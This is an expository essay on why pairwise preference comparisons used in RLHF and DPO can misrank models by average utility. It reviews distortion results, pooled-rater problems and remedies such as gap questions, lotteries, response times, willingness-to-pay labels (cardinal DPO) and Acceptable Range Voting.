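Careful is the best single strategy, although it is not the best on any query. The Borda count, a voting rule that awards a point for each rival beaten, gives Direct 4 points, Careful 3 and Lookup 2. Standard RLHF favors the Borda winner when every pair appears equally often, so it would choose Direct.

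Replacing the Borda count with a more sophisticated rule would not solve the problem. If Careful were worth 0.1 on every query instead of 0.9, every comparison would have the same result, but Direct would be the best choice. A model that recognized the queries could learn from the rankings alone to use Direct for the first two and Lookup for the third.

Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They prove that with noiseless comparisons, distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm.

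To see where the square root comes from, suppose a model has 100 strategies and cannot distinguish between queries. The queries fall into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 is best for group 1, strategy 2 for group 2, and so on, and the remaining strategies have the same order for every query. The algorithm uses these rankings to assign a probability to each strategy. At least one of the ten favorites, say strategy 7, must get a probability of 10% or less.

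The rankings are compatible with the following utilities. Strategy 7 gives queries in group 7 a utility of 1, and every other strategy gives them almost nothing. All other queries get about 0.01 from every strategy. The algorithm's average utility is at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Always using strategy 7 would give 0.109, 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the ratio is 51. The full proof covers models that can distinguish some queries. It assigns queries to groups so evenly that each representation receives a similar mix of groups.

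This is a worst case, with utilities chosen to make the algorithm perform badly, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary developer loses. Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem is likely to appear in reasoning, because a cautious strategy resembles Careful in the example: it often wastes effort but occasionally prevents a wrong answer. They produced two correct answers to each of a set of math and logic questions, one in which the model went back over its work and one in which it didn't. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of human raters, preferred the direct answer in 52% to 94% of cases, depending on the questions and the instructions. A reader who has two correct answers may well be right to prefer the direct one. The experiment supports the claim that comparisons can discourage caution, but it can't be used to estimate the resulting loss.

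### Which premise makes the difference

These impossibility results are compatible with Kallus's theorem because they start from different premises. They seem to conflict because the theorem shows that, with a single unknown link, utilities can be identified up to a common scale and a shift for each prompt, and Whitfill and Slocum show that this information is enough to rank models.

The most obvious difference is that Kallus's theorem needs raters who sometimes choose the worse answer, but Zhao and colleagues show in an extension of their theorem that this noise is not enough by itself. In the extension, a person choosing between outputs with utilities u and v picks the first with probability u/(u + v). Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 produce a 75% choice rate, and so do 0.009 and 0.003. Multiplying all the utilities for one query by a constant does not change how people answer, so the developer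 cannot tell an important query from a trivial one. The distortion now grows roughly in proportion to the number of strategies. This bound is larger than the noiseless one because Zhao and colleagues no longer require each query's utilities to add up to 1.

This noisy response has a shared logistic link that acts on differences in log utility, because u/(u + v) equals σ(log u − log v). Kallus's theorem therefore applies to log utility and leaves a free shift for each prompt. Adding a constant to log utility multiplies utility, so a shift that would be harmless in utility itself becomes an unknown scale for each prompt. A developer who relies on a shared link must therefore assume that it acts on differences in the quantity she wants to average.

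The range of available models matters too. If the developer can train a model that gives the best answer to every prompt, that model also has the highest average value.

| Situation | Can unlimited comparisons identify the best model? |
|---|---|
| One available model gives the best answer to every prompt | yes, even if each pair has its own link |
| Trade-offs between prompts, no noise | not in general |
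| Trade-offs, noisy answers, unknown scale for each prompt | not in general |
| Trade-offs, one strictly increasing link on utility gaps for all prompts, rich set of outputs | yes |

Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on the last row. One reason is that an analyst would have to know in advance how noise relates to strength of preference. Kallus's theorem removes most of that worry, since the analyst doesn't need to know the curve's shape. Their other reason is harder to answer, because raters' mistakes may be unrelated to how important a difference is. For example, a rater can overlook a serious error in a long proof more easily than a typo in its first line.

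Developers can also collect a little cardinal information. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant by using a number of cardinal questions proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. Whitfill and Slocum ask raters how much money an improvement is worth, and other researchers use the time people take to answer.

### Pooled answers from people who disagree

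Most preference datasets mix answers from many people, and the reward model gets no information about who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students.

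Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility by seeing this information and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 20. The average gain is 3.2, but the information wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the poorer students gained only 2, the average would be a loss of 0.4, but the win rate would still be 20%, because it measures how many people want the information and not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm that receives only pooled comparisons of this kind can always rank the options by average utility.

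What the usual Bradley–Terry fit does recover is the order of the options' win rates, or Borda scores. An option's win rate is the probability that it beats another option drawn at random from the set. When every pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting rewards r satisfy, for each option a,

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a over b),

where both sums run over all options b. The right side is a's win rate times the number of options. The left side rises with r(a), in the same way for every option. An option with a higher win rate must therefore get a higher reward. The argument uses nothing about how people actually choose, so it holds even if nobody follows the logistic curve.

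Win rates can misrank answers by average utility even when the majority ranks every pair correctly. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers a, b, c, with utilities of 10, 1 and 0. The other 45% rank them b, c, a, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The average utility is 5.5 for a, 1.45 for b and 0.45 for c, and a majority agrees with that order for every pair. But b has the highest average win rate against the other two answers, 72.5% compared with 55% for a, because everyone prefers b to c while 45% of people put a last. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted rewards can fail to match the order of average utilities even when the majority agrees with that order on every pair.

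Their experiments used a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. As a remedy, they trained reward models to output a range of scores for each answer and used a low value from that range. In the best case, this reduced the rate to 13%, and the model judged helpfulness nearly as accurately as before. A wide range indicates that raters disagree about an answer, but its width in units of utility still depends on the assumed model of choice.

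### How much average utility pooled comparisons can lose

If people make mistakes, pooled comparisons contain some information about strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much. In their model every person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a logistic link of known steepness β, the same for everyone. Each person answers a single question. Even with infinitely many people, no method can guarantee a distortion below

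(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when the number of outputs is large.

Their proof describes a population whose answers can't be used to find the best output. When β = 5, about 2.5% of people value one special output at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special output at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses the special output over any other, while the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of outputs splits 50–50 and no method can tell which output is special. Yet its average utility is 0.0247, about 2.5 times the 0.0098 of each other output.

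A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of outputs that no rival mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. The guarantee follows from a property of the logistic curve. For any person with utilities u(x) and u(y) between 0 and 1,

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·u(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2)·u(y).

The right side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over people. If x is drawn from the Nash mixture and y from the mixture with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero on average, because nothing beats the Nash mixture. The highest average utility is therefore at most (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2) times the Nash mixture's average utility, and this factor equals the formula above.

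| β | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion guaranteed by Nash learning | Upper bound on distortion for standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column applies only if training can move the model any distance from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. Developers normally keep the two close. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under this restriction, but the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β.

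Gölz and colleagues show this with three outputs and β equal to 10. In their example, one person in 5,000 values only output b, and everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all comparisons that include a or b are against c, and both almost always lose. But b loses slightly less often, because the few people who value it almost always pick it, so RLHF gives b a higher reward than a. If the reference policy hardly ever produces c, training can only shift the model between a and b. Training shifts it to b, although the average utility of a is about 500 times as high.

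Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous models, also uses a Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues conclude that its top-ranked model could be worth far less to the average user than another model on the list. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, which can make the problem worse.

The guarantees are weaker still for a monotone-robust protocol, because they depend on β. With enough outputs, distortion grows without limit as the link gets steeper, and a class containing every monotone link includes arbitrarily steep ones. But the impossibility result for all methods applies only when each person answers once. If someone answers many questions under her own name, the analyst can learn her utility gaps and add them to other people's. A designer who cares about average utility should therefore record who gave each answer and ask each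 person more than once.

Adding gaps across people requires another assumption, about how their links compare. If a hurried rater's logistic link is half as steep as a careful rater's, an analyst who assumes one link for both will conclude that the hurried rater cares half as much about everything. No paired comparisons can correct this, because doubling her utilities and halving the steepness of her link leaves all her answers the same. An analyst who assumes a shared link is therefore also deciding how much each person's preferences count.

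Knowing something about users can reduce the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a model that can respond differently to members of different groups, which may overlap. It matches Gölz and colleagues' bound within every group at once, and the distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favorite answer. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings, so the logistic assumption held by construction.

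Brodkey and colleagues guarantee that, within each group, no fixed mixture of answers wins comparisons against the trained model by more than a small margin. This part of their guarantee holds whatever rule produces people's choices. They use the logistic link only to convert this result about wins into one about utility.

### Group averages of ratings

A developer who asks for ratings and compares the averages faces an objection from research on happiness. Economists in that field have made such comparisons for decades, but Bond and Lang (2014) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that they are almost never valid. They consider surveys in which people describe themselves as very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Their objection holds even if everyone reports honestly and uses the categories in the same way.

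In one of their examples, 20% of group K are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. In group L the shares are 28%, 53% and 19%. If happiness follows a normal distribution in each group and the boundaries between categories are at 0 and 1, group K has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, while group L has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Group L therefore appears happier on average.

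Replacing every happiness level X with −e^(−2X) keeps everyone in the same order, because the function is increasing, so everyone ticks the same box. The means become −0.745 for K and −0.767 for L, so K now appears happier. The means switch order because L is more spread out and has more people at the very bottom, where the new scale stretches differences. No increasing transformation could reverse the means if one group were at least as happy as the other at every percentile. For two normal distributions, this condition requires exactly equal variances, which essentially never happens.

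Bond and Lang (2019) report that plausible transformations reverse the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research. They also consistently found that different groups use the response categories differently.

How damaging this is depends on which scales are believable. The transformation above makes a fall from 0 to −1 count 7.4 times as much as a rise from 0 to 1, which a reader may find excessive. The survey answers can't show which scales are believable, but outside evidence might. Bond and Lang accept that restricting the scales could support firm conclusions in some cases, but add that researchers would have to apply the restrictions consistently instead of choosing a convenient scale for each finding.

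An article on the economics site VoxEU proposes comparing medians instead of means. An increasing transformation keeps everyone in the same order, so it can't reverse the order of two medians. But in the example, both medians fall in the "pretty happy" category, so the survey alone doesn't show which is higher. Medians also don't reflect how much the extremes matter. In the opening example, A's median lead over B is +1, so someone comparing medians would choose A even though its average is lower.

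### When averaging is harmless

In a large family of cases, the average win rate indicates the better option under any monotone link. Suppose A's lead over B varies across prompts or people but is symmetric around its mean, so a lead 3 units above the mean is as common as one 3 units below it. Then if A is better on average, its expected win rate is at least 50%.

The proof takes a few lines. Let m be the mean lead, with m > 0. By symmetry, leads of m + s and m − s are equally common. Any link F that treats the two sides alike satisfies F(m − s) = 1 − F(s − m), so the average win rate over these two leads is

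1/2 + [F(s + m) − F(s − m)]/2.

Since s + m is larger than s − m and F never decreases, this is at least 1/2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a related condition for ranking many options. If people's utilities deviate from each option's average independently across options and with the same distribution, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by average utility, provided that small leads affect the result at all. The lead of one option over another is then symmetric around its mean, and the same unknown link applies to every pair of averages, so the pooled answers satisfy reading (a).

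Both conditions fail when one model wins often by a little and loses rarely by a lot, as A does. This is common in safety problems, where a model may be slightly more pleasant in most conversations and dangerous in a few. A designer can't check the symmetry from win rates alone, but can often tell from a sample of the losing prompts whether some losses are much more serious than the wins.

Averaging is safe when one option is at least as good as the other in every case. It is also safe when the link is nearly linear over the relevant range, although small gaps in value then split people's answers almost evenly, so many answers are needed. If people compare whole batches of outputs, they do some of the averaging themselves before the link applies.

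### Whether the mean is the right target

Not everyone thinks a chatbot should maximize average utility. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, judge preference training by standards from voting theory. One is Condorcet consistency, which requires a method to rank a response first if a majority prefers it to every other response. Under this standard, failing to maximize average utility would not count as a defect.

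Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF usually meets the standard because developers typically collect only one label for each pair, and a response that wins all its comparisons then gets the highest reward. But that response may not be the one most people prefer to each alternative. In the earlier example with 55% and 45% of people, a majority prefers a to both other answers. If a different random person judges each pair, a wins both its comparisons 30% of the time, while b wins both of its own 45% of the time. Xiao and colleagues' other proposal avoids this problem by collecting several labels for each pair and training on the majority's choice, so a would win given enough raters.

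A majority standard is attractive for a monotone-robust protocol because it requires only the sign of each person's preference. It remains valid even if every pair has its own link, as long as people choose the output they prefer more often than not and the analyst can establish each person's choice. It also avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a Pell Grant example that favors the average, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

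These arguments are strongest when the average is taken over people. When it is taken over one person's prompts, that person gets both the small improvements and the large failures, so she has good reason to care about their sizes. If A gives a user slightly better prose on two days out of three and dangerous medical advice on the third, she would not choose A just because it wins more often.

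## Eliciting strength of preference with ordinal questions and with money

When two chatbots win on different prompts, knowing which one wins on each prompt is not enough to pick the better one. A designer who is unsure of the shape of the link can still learn how much better one answer is than another by asking people questions other than which answer they prefer. Each kind of question needs its own assumption, and some of these assumptions are easier to check than the shape of the link.

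### Which improvement is larger?

The most direct way to elicit strength of preference is to show a rater two pairs of answers, possibly to different prompts, and ask in which pair the better answer is the bigger improvement on the worse one. This helps when there are two prompts and model M is better on one while model N is better on the other, a case that ordinary comparisons can't resolve. If the prompts are equally common, one such question is enough, because M is the better model exactly when its lead is larger than N's.

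Gap questions, which ask the rater which of two improvements is larger, still get ordinal answers. If she picks the larger improvement more often than not, her majority answer identifies the larger one, even if her noise differs between questions. These questions need no link shared by all pairs because the rater compares the sizes herself, for example by reporting that correcting dangerous medical advice matters more than correcting a typo.

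Gap questions can also produce ratios. The designer sets the utility of the worst answer in a pool to 0 and the best to 1. If the rater finds the gap between the worst answer and some answer m as large as the gap between m and the best, then m has a utility of 0.5. Finding the midpoint of each of those gaps gives answers with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. A small pool may have no answer exactly in the middle, in which case the designer gets bounds on the utilities instead.

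All this assumes that the rater has a sense of differences in value and that the differences she perceives add up. The designer can test the second assumption. If the rater judges the step from a to b larger than the step from a′ to b′, and the step from b to c larger than the step from b′ to c′, she should also judge the step from a to c larger than the step from a′ to c′. But a rater who judges improvements by ratios would pass this test too. She would call the step from a utility of 1 to 2 equal to the step from 2 to 4, so the designer would recover the logarithm of utility. Adding up these logarithms over prompts can favor the wrong model.

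The rater also has to read up to four answers per question, and twenty answers form 190 pairs, which gives 17,955 pairs of pairs to ask about. Zhao and colleagues suggest a cruder version that takes less effort, in which raters call a tie unless one answer is significantly better. This separates large gaps from small ones, but it only helps in tasks where a coarse notion of success is enough.

### Choices between lotteries

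In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a sure outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse one. Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to the question about cooked rice: a complete one (B), a correct but brief one (M), and an off-topic one (W). The rater chooses between a system that always gives M and a system that gives B with probability p and W otherwise. She prefers M when p is 0.5 and the lottery when p is 0.99. The designer narrows the range between these values to find the p at which she is indifferent, say 0.9.

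If W has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 1, the lottery's average utility is 0.9. M therefore has a utility of 0.9, and the step from W to M is nine times the step from M to B. The rater only made choices, without stating a number for any answer, and the designer used only the point at which her choices flipped.

Choosing between chatbots is itself a choice between lotteries, so the old dispute about whether utilities inferred from lottery choices measure strength of feeling matters less here. Whitfill and Slocum show that a preference between models can be represented by an average utility exactly when it is complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that someone who prefers x to y must also prefer a mixture of x and z to the same mixture of y and z. If a rater's lottery choices obey these axioms, the utilities inferred from them are the right ones for choosing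 a model.

Many people's choices do not obey them. In particular, people tend to treat a 90% chance as if it were smaller. A weighting curve that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to choices between gambles in 1992 gives it a weight of 0.71. If the rater weighs probabilities this way, M has a utility of 0.71, and the step from W to M is only 2.5 times the step from M to B, instead of 9 times, even though her choices are the same.

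In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a method that removes this dependence. It uses two reference answers, r and a better one, R, both worse than the answers the designer wants to measure. The starting answer is x₀.

1. Offer the rater a coin toss between x₀ and R, or a coin toss between some answer x and r. Because R is better than r, x has to be better than x₀ to make up for it. Find the answer x₁ that leaves her indifferent.
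2. Do the same with x₁ in place of x₀, and call the answer that leaves her indifferent x₂.
3. Let w be the weight she gives to the better outcome of a coin toss. The first indifference means that w[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w)[u(R) − u(r)]. The second means that w[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] equals the same right-hand side.

The steps from x₀ to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are therefore equal, whatever w is. If w is 0.5, each step equals the gap between r and R. If w is 0.42, as on Tversky and Kahneman's curve, each step is 1.38 times that gap. The designer doesn't need to know w, because equal steps are enough to measure other gaps.

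Lottery questions have to be asked in a longer series, and they require finely graded answers. With money, the experimenter can raise x a cent at a time until the person is indifferent. With text, someone has to find or write an answer of just the right quality, and an error in x₁ carries over to x₂ and every later step. Lottery questions are therefore easier to use for placing a few answers on a scale than for labeling a large dataset.

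### Bundles of prompts and whole models

The trade-off method can use two prompts that the rater cares about instead of the two sides of a coin, with x answering one prompt and r or R answering the other. The algebra is the same if her utilities add up across prompts, with w and 1 − w representing the prompts' importance. A designer who only wants to choose between two models can simply show the rater each model's answers to several prompts and ask which set she prefers.

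In the earlier example with three prompts, the logistic and normal links led to opposite conclusions about which chatbot was better for a person. She can settle the question without any link by choosing between the two sets of three answers.

Bundles also help when no one can list all the prompts. Suppose again that model A is better than model B by 1 on two thirds of prompts and worse by 10 on the rest. A rater who makes no mistakes prefers A on 67% of single prompts, 44% of random bundles of two, and 13% of random bundles of five. By the law of large numbers, the model with the higher average, here B, wins a share of bundles that approaches 100% as the bundles grow.

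This can require very large bundles if the failures are rare. If A fails badly on one prompt in a thousand, 99% of ten-prompt bundles will contain no failure. The designer can put a known failure into the bundle and tell the rater how often it happens, but that turns the question into a lottery and brings back the problem of distorted probabilities.

The rater also has to weigh the answers against each other instead of counting wins or remembering only the worst one. One can partly check this by adding the same answer to both bundles, which should not change her choice. The main burden is the amount of reading, which grows quickly. Whitfill and Slocum remark that someone might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

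### Response times

People usually decide faster when a choice is easy. In *Time will tell*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer assume that this relationship is monotone. When a person compares x with y, the utility of x exceeds that of y by v, which can be negative and varies from one occasion to the next. She picks x if v is positive, and her response time is r(|v|), where r is an unknown decreasing function. The analyst wants to know the average of v.

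Choice frequencies alone give no information about this average unless the analyst restricts how v can vary. In one of the paper's examples, a person whose taste for risk changes over time chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility because she sometimes prefers it by a wide margin and never prefers the sure payment by as much.

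Response times can rule out such a reversal. Suppose that by every deadline, whether 2 seconds or 20, the person has picked x at least as often as y. Her picks of x within t seconds are the occasions on which x led by at least some amount s. Her picks of y within t seconds are the occasions on which y led by at least the same s. Leads of that size therefore favor x at least as often as y, for every s. Since

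average of v = ∫₀^∞ [P(v > s) − P(v < −s)] ds,

the average cannot be negative. The argument uses only that r falls and that it is the same function whichever option she picks.

If people comparing models A and B take 5 seconds to judge a gap of 10 and 20 seconds to judge a gap of 1, then after 5 seconds B has won a third of all comparisons and A has won none. A takes the lead only at 20 seconds. The condition therefore fails for A, which keeps the analyst from concluding that A is better just because it wins two thirds of the time. It also fails for B, so she cannot conclude that B is better either.

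If we also assume that leads vary symmetrically around their average, we can use response times to rank average leads even when each pair has its own link. Suppose a person picks z over x 80% of the time, with an average lead of m. By symmetry, leads above 2m are as common as leads below zero, so they make up 20% of all occasions, or a quarter of those on which she picks z. Larger leads produce faster choices, so the slowest of the fastest quarter of her z choices takes r(2m) seconds. Suppose this is 6 seconds. If she picks z over y only 60% of the time, the same calculation uses the slowest of the fastest two thirds of her z choices (0.4/0.6). If that choice takes 4 seconds, z's average lead over y is larger than its average lead over x, although z beats y less often. An analyst who assumed one link for both pairs would have concluded the opposite.

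*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) works out in general what response times can identify. An analyst who knew the function r exactly could recover the whole distribution of leads. If she knows only that r is monotone, she recovers the distribution up to an unknown stretching of its scale, and a conclusion is valid if it holds under every stretching she allows. In effect, an unknown time curve has replaced the unknown link. The analyst can learn the sign of an average or the order of two gaps, but finding the exact ratio of two gaps would again require a known curve or further structure.

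The same idea bears on Bond and Lang's objection to happiness surveys that an analyst can reverse a comparison of group averages by stretching the scale. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) surveyed about 8,000 people online to test whether those with stronger views answer faster. They followed each question with another, such as whether someone who had answered "rather happy" was very or only moderately happy. They adjusted response times for each person's general speed, measured by how long that person took to state their marital status. In all 28 comparisons, the people who gave the more extreme follow-up answer had answered the first question faster, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level.

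They could often rank groups by average satisfaction with work or social life, but often not by average patience. Questions with two answer categories worked better than questions with three, which did not let them establish any group difference. Someone in the middle category moves closer to one boundary as she moves away from the other, so her response speed does not show where in the category she falls.

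Recording response times is the easiest remedy to adopt because it requires no extra work from raters. But I don't expect it to transfer easily to long chatbot answers, where raters spend most of their time reading.

A serious error can also be harder to spot than a typo, so the larger gap would produce the slower response. Showing both answers first and starting the clock only when the question appears would exclude some of the reading time, but it would not fix this second problem.

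### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum ask raters to pick the better of two answers and then enter the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. In a variant, raters value each improvement relative to a reference improvement that counts as 1. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgments of answer pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset.

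Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made the judgments for about $15 an hour. They reported informally that naming a sum made each item take 6 to 10% longer. In an example with a high sum (6.34), the rejected answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In an example with a low sum (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the preferred one was more formal and informative.

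Whitfill and Slocum modify DPO, which ordinarily fits a logistic curve to the choices, so that it can train on the sums. Their version, cardinal DPO, minimizes the squared error between the stated sum and the difference in the model's implied rewards for the two answers, without using a link. On held-out pairs, its squared error in predicting the sums was 56% lower than that of ordinary DPO. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained to predict sums should get their general size right even if it learns little about which improvements matter.

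The first experiment tests the method against people's preferences between whole models. The two models differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could judge each model as a whole. She first compared and priced the answers to each prompt, then said which model she preferred. Each training method used her prompt-level judgments to choose a mixture of the two models, and succeeded if it put more weight on the model she preferred.

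| | All cases (N = 401) | Cases where the methods disagreed (N = 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal DPO | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because the labeler's indifference counted as a success for both methods. They imply 12 such ties, 32 cases in which only cardinal DPO succeeded, and 4 in which only ordinary DPO did. Cardinal DPO clearly won, but two features of the design favor it. The same person supplied the sums and the final verdict, so she could have reached the verdict by adding up her own sums. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the labeling set-up and expanded the one with promising results.

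The second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model replaced the human rater and labeled pairs of answers, giving cardinal DPO the exact difference in reward and ordinary DPO only its sign. Mistral-7B, a small language model, achieved a 50% higher average reward when trained with cardinal DPO than with ordinary DPO. Cardinal DPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Because the simulated labels were exact, the experiment shows how much accurate cardinal labels could help, but it doesn't measure how much people's stated sums do.

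The third experiment repeated the training with the human data:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, for improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
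| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since cardinal DPO loses some accuracy on style and gains some on substance. But both methods barely beat a coin toss, which would favor the preferred answer 50% of the time. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The first row becomes 50.0% against 65.0% with a penalty a tenth as large, and both methods score 34.0% with one two and a half times as large. The experiment with three prompts is better evidence than the training run that the sums carry information.

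### What the sums assume

None of the labelers paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a review of experiments in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ greatly. Uniform exaggeration would do no harm, because doubling every sum leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Exaggeration that varies with the subject could change the ranking, for instance if labelers overstate what they would pay for safety because it sounds responsible. Bonuses for agreeing with others may have added to this problem by rewarding labelers for guessing the usual answer.

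Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility is linear in money, which makes the sums proportional to the gaps in utility. This is reasonable for small sums but doubtful when one improvement saves a labeler a minute and another might save her life, because her budget limits what she can offer for the second. To make sums comparable across people, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's sums by the standard deviation of that labeler's sums. This removes the effect of wealth but assumes that all labelers care equally about the answers overall.

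The most serious worry for a monotone-robust protocol is that the amount of money a rater states may itself be distorted, in which case asking for it replaces an unknown link function with an unknown reporting function. Suppose a rater states the square root of what an improvement is worth to her. One model offers an improvement worth 9 on one prompt, and its rival offers an improvement worth 1 on each of four other prompts. The first model is better by 9 to 4, but the stated amounts total 3 for the first model and 4 for its rival, so the designer picks the rival.

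To test whether the reporting function is linear, the designer can ask the rater to price two improvements separately and together. If the joint price equals the sum of the separate prices for gaps of many sizes, the function must be linear, by the same equation that fixes the scale in Kallus's theorem. The designer should ask for the separate prices and the joint price on different days, or the rater may add up the numbers she remembers.

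Even if the test fails, a higher sum means a larger gap, as long as the rater distorts all improvements in the same monotone way. The designer can then keep only the order of the sums, which gives her the same information as many gap questions for 6 to 10% more time per item.

### A few cardinal questions among many comparisons

A designer can also collect mostly comparisons and add a few cardinal questions. With a ranking, the answers to these questions also limit the possible values of items the person wasn't asked to value. If a person ranks a above b above c, and values a at 10 and c at 8, then b must be worth between 8 and 10.

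In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) study how many such questions are enough. A group of people has ranked m options, and the designer wants the option with the highest total value. With rankings alone, the distortion of any rule that doesn't use chance can grow in proportion to m². If each person also states the value of her favorite, and the designer picks the option with the highest stated total, distortion is at most m.

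Their main method, Acceptable Range Voting, places the questions more cleverly. With 1,024 options it works like this:

1. Ask each person how much she values her favorite.
2. Find the last option in her ranking that is worth at least 1/1.88 of her favorite. A binary search does this in about ten questions, because each question about an option halfway down the remaining range rules out half of it.
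3. Repeat with nine lower thresholds, each 1.88 times lower than the one before. The lowest is 1/545 of the favorite's value.
4. Treat every option as worth the highest threshold it reaches, and options below the lowest threshold as worth nothing. Pick the option with the highest total.

Rounding down in step 4 understates values by a factor of at most 1.88. For each person, every ignored option at the bottom is worth less than 1/545 of their favorite. The winner's total is at least 1/1,024 of the combined value of everyone's favorites, since at least one of the 1,024 options must account for that much. The ignored values can therefore add at most 1,024/545, or 1.88, times the winner's total to any rival. Adding the two factors gives a distortion of at most 3.76.

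The method uses about log₂ m thresholds and about log₂ m questions for each, which is where the squared logarithm comes from:

| Options | Cardinal questions per person | Guaranteed distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 37 | 3.6 |
| 1,024 | 101 | 3.8 |

With 16 options, the method asks more questions than there are options, so the designer would do better to ask for every value directly. The method saves many questions only when there are many options. With a single threshold, 11 questions per person are enough for 1,024 options, but the guarantee weakens to 64.

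Only the first question needs a numerical reply. The others can be yes-or-no questions such as "Is this answer at least twice as good as that one?" If each person's values add up to the same total, even the first question is unnecessary. Replies that are wrong by a constant factor only make the constant in the result larger. The result does not hold under an arbitrary monotone distortion, because a person who reports the square root of each value is off by a factor that grows with the value. "Twice as good" also requires a meaningful zero, and the proof assumes that no option has a negative value, which a harmful answer may have.

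*Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that any deterministic rule must ask each person at least on the order of log m questions to keep distortion below a constant. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture by Amanatidis and colleagues that this many questions would also be enough. In another format, each person marks every option she values above a stated threshold. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024) reports a result by Ebadian and colleagues that one well-chosen threshold reduces distortion to the order of √m.

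Zhao and colleagues cite Acceptable Range Voting as a remedy for training, with a model's strategies as the options and users' queries as the voters. They suggest that the cardinal data could take the form of flags on especially poor answers, among others. However, the budget applies to each voter, so a model with 1,024 strategies would require about 100 cardinal questions for every query in the sample. The answers would also have to be on a common scale across queries. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to design and calibrate such questions remains open.

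### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Burden on the rater | Assumption in place of a known link | What the designer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap comparisons | Up to four answers per question | She can compare differences, and they add up | Order of gaps across prompts; ratios with many outputs |
| Standard gamble | Several choices per output | She maximizes average utility and takes probabilities at face value | Ratios of gaps |
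| Trade-off method | A long chain of choices among finely graded outputs | She weighs the same chance the same way each time | Equal steps, and so ratios |
| Bundles | Much more reading | Values add up across prompts | Which model is better in total |
| Response times | None | Larger gaps produce faster answers, on one time curve | Sign of an average, sometimes; order of gaps if noise is symmetric |
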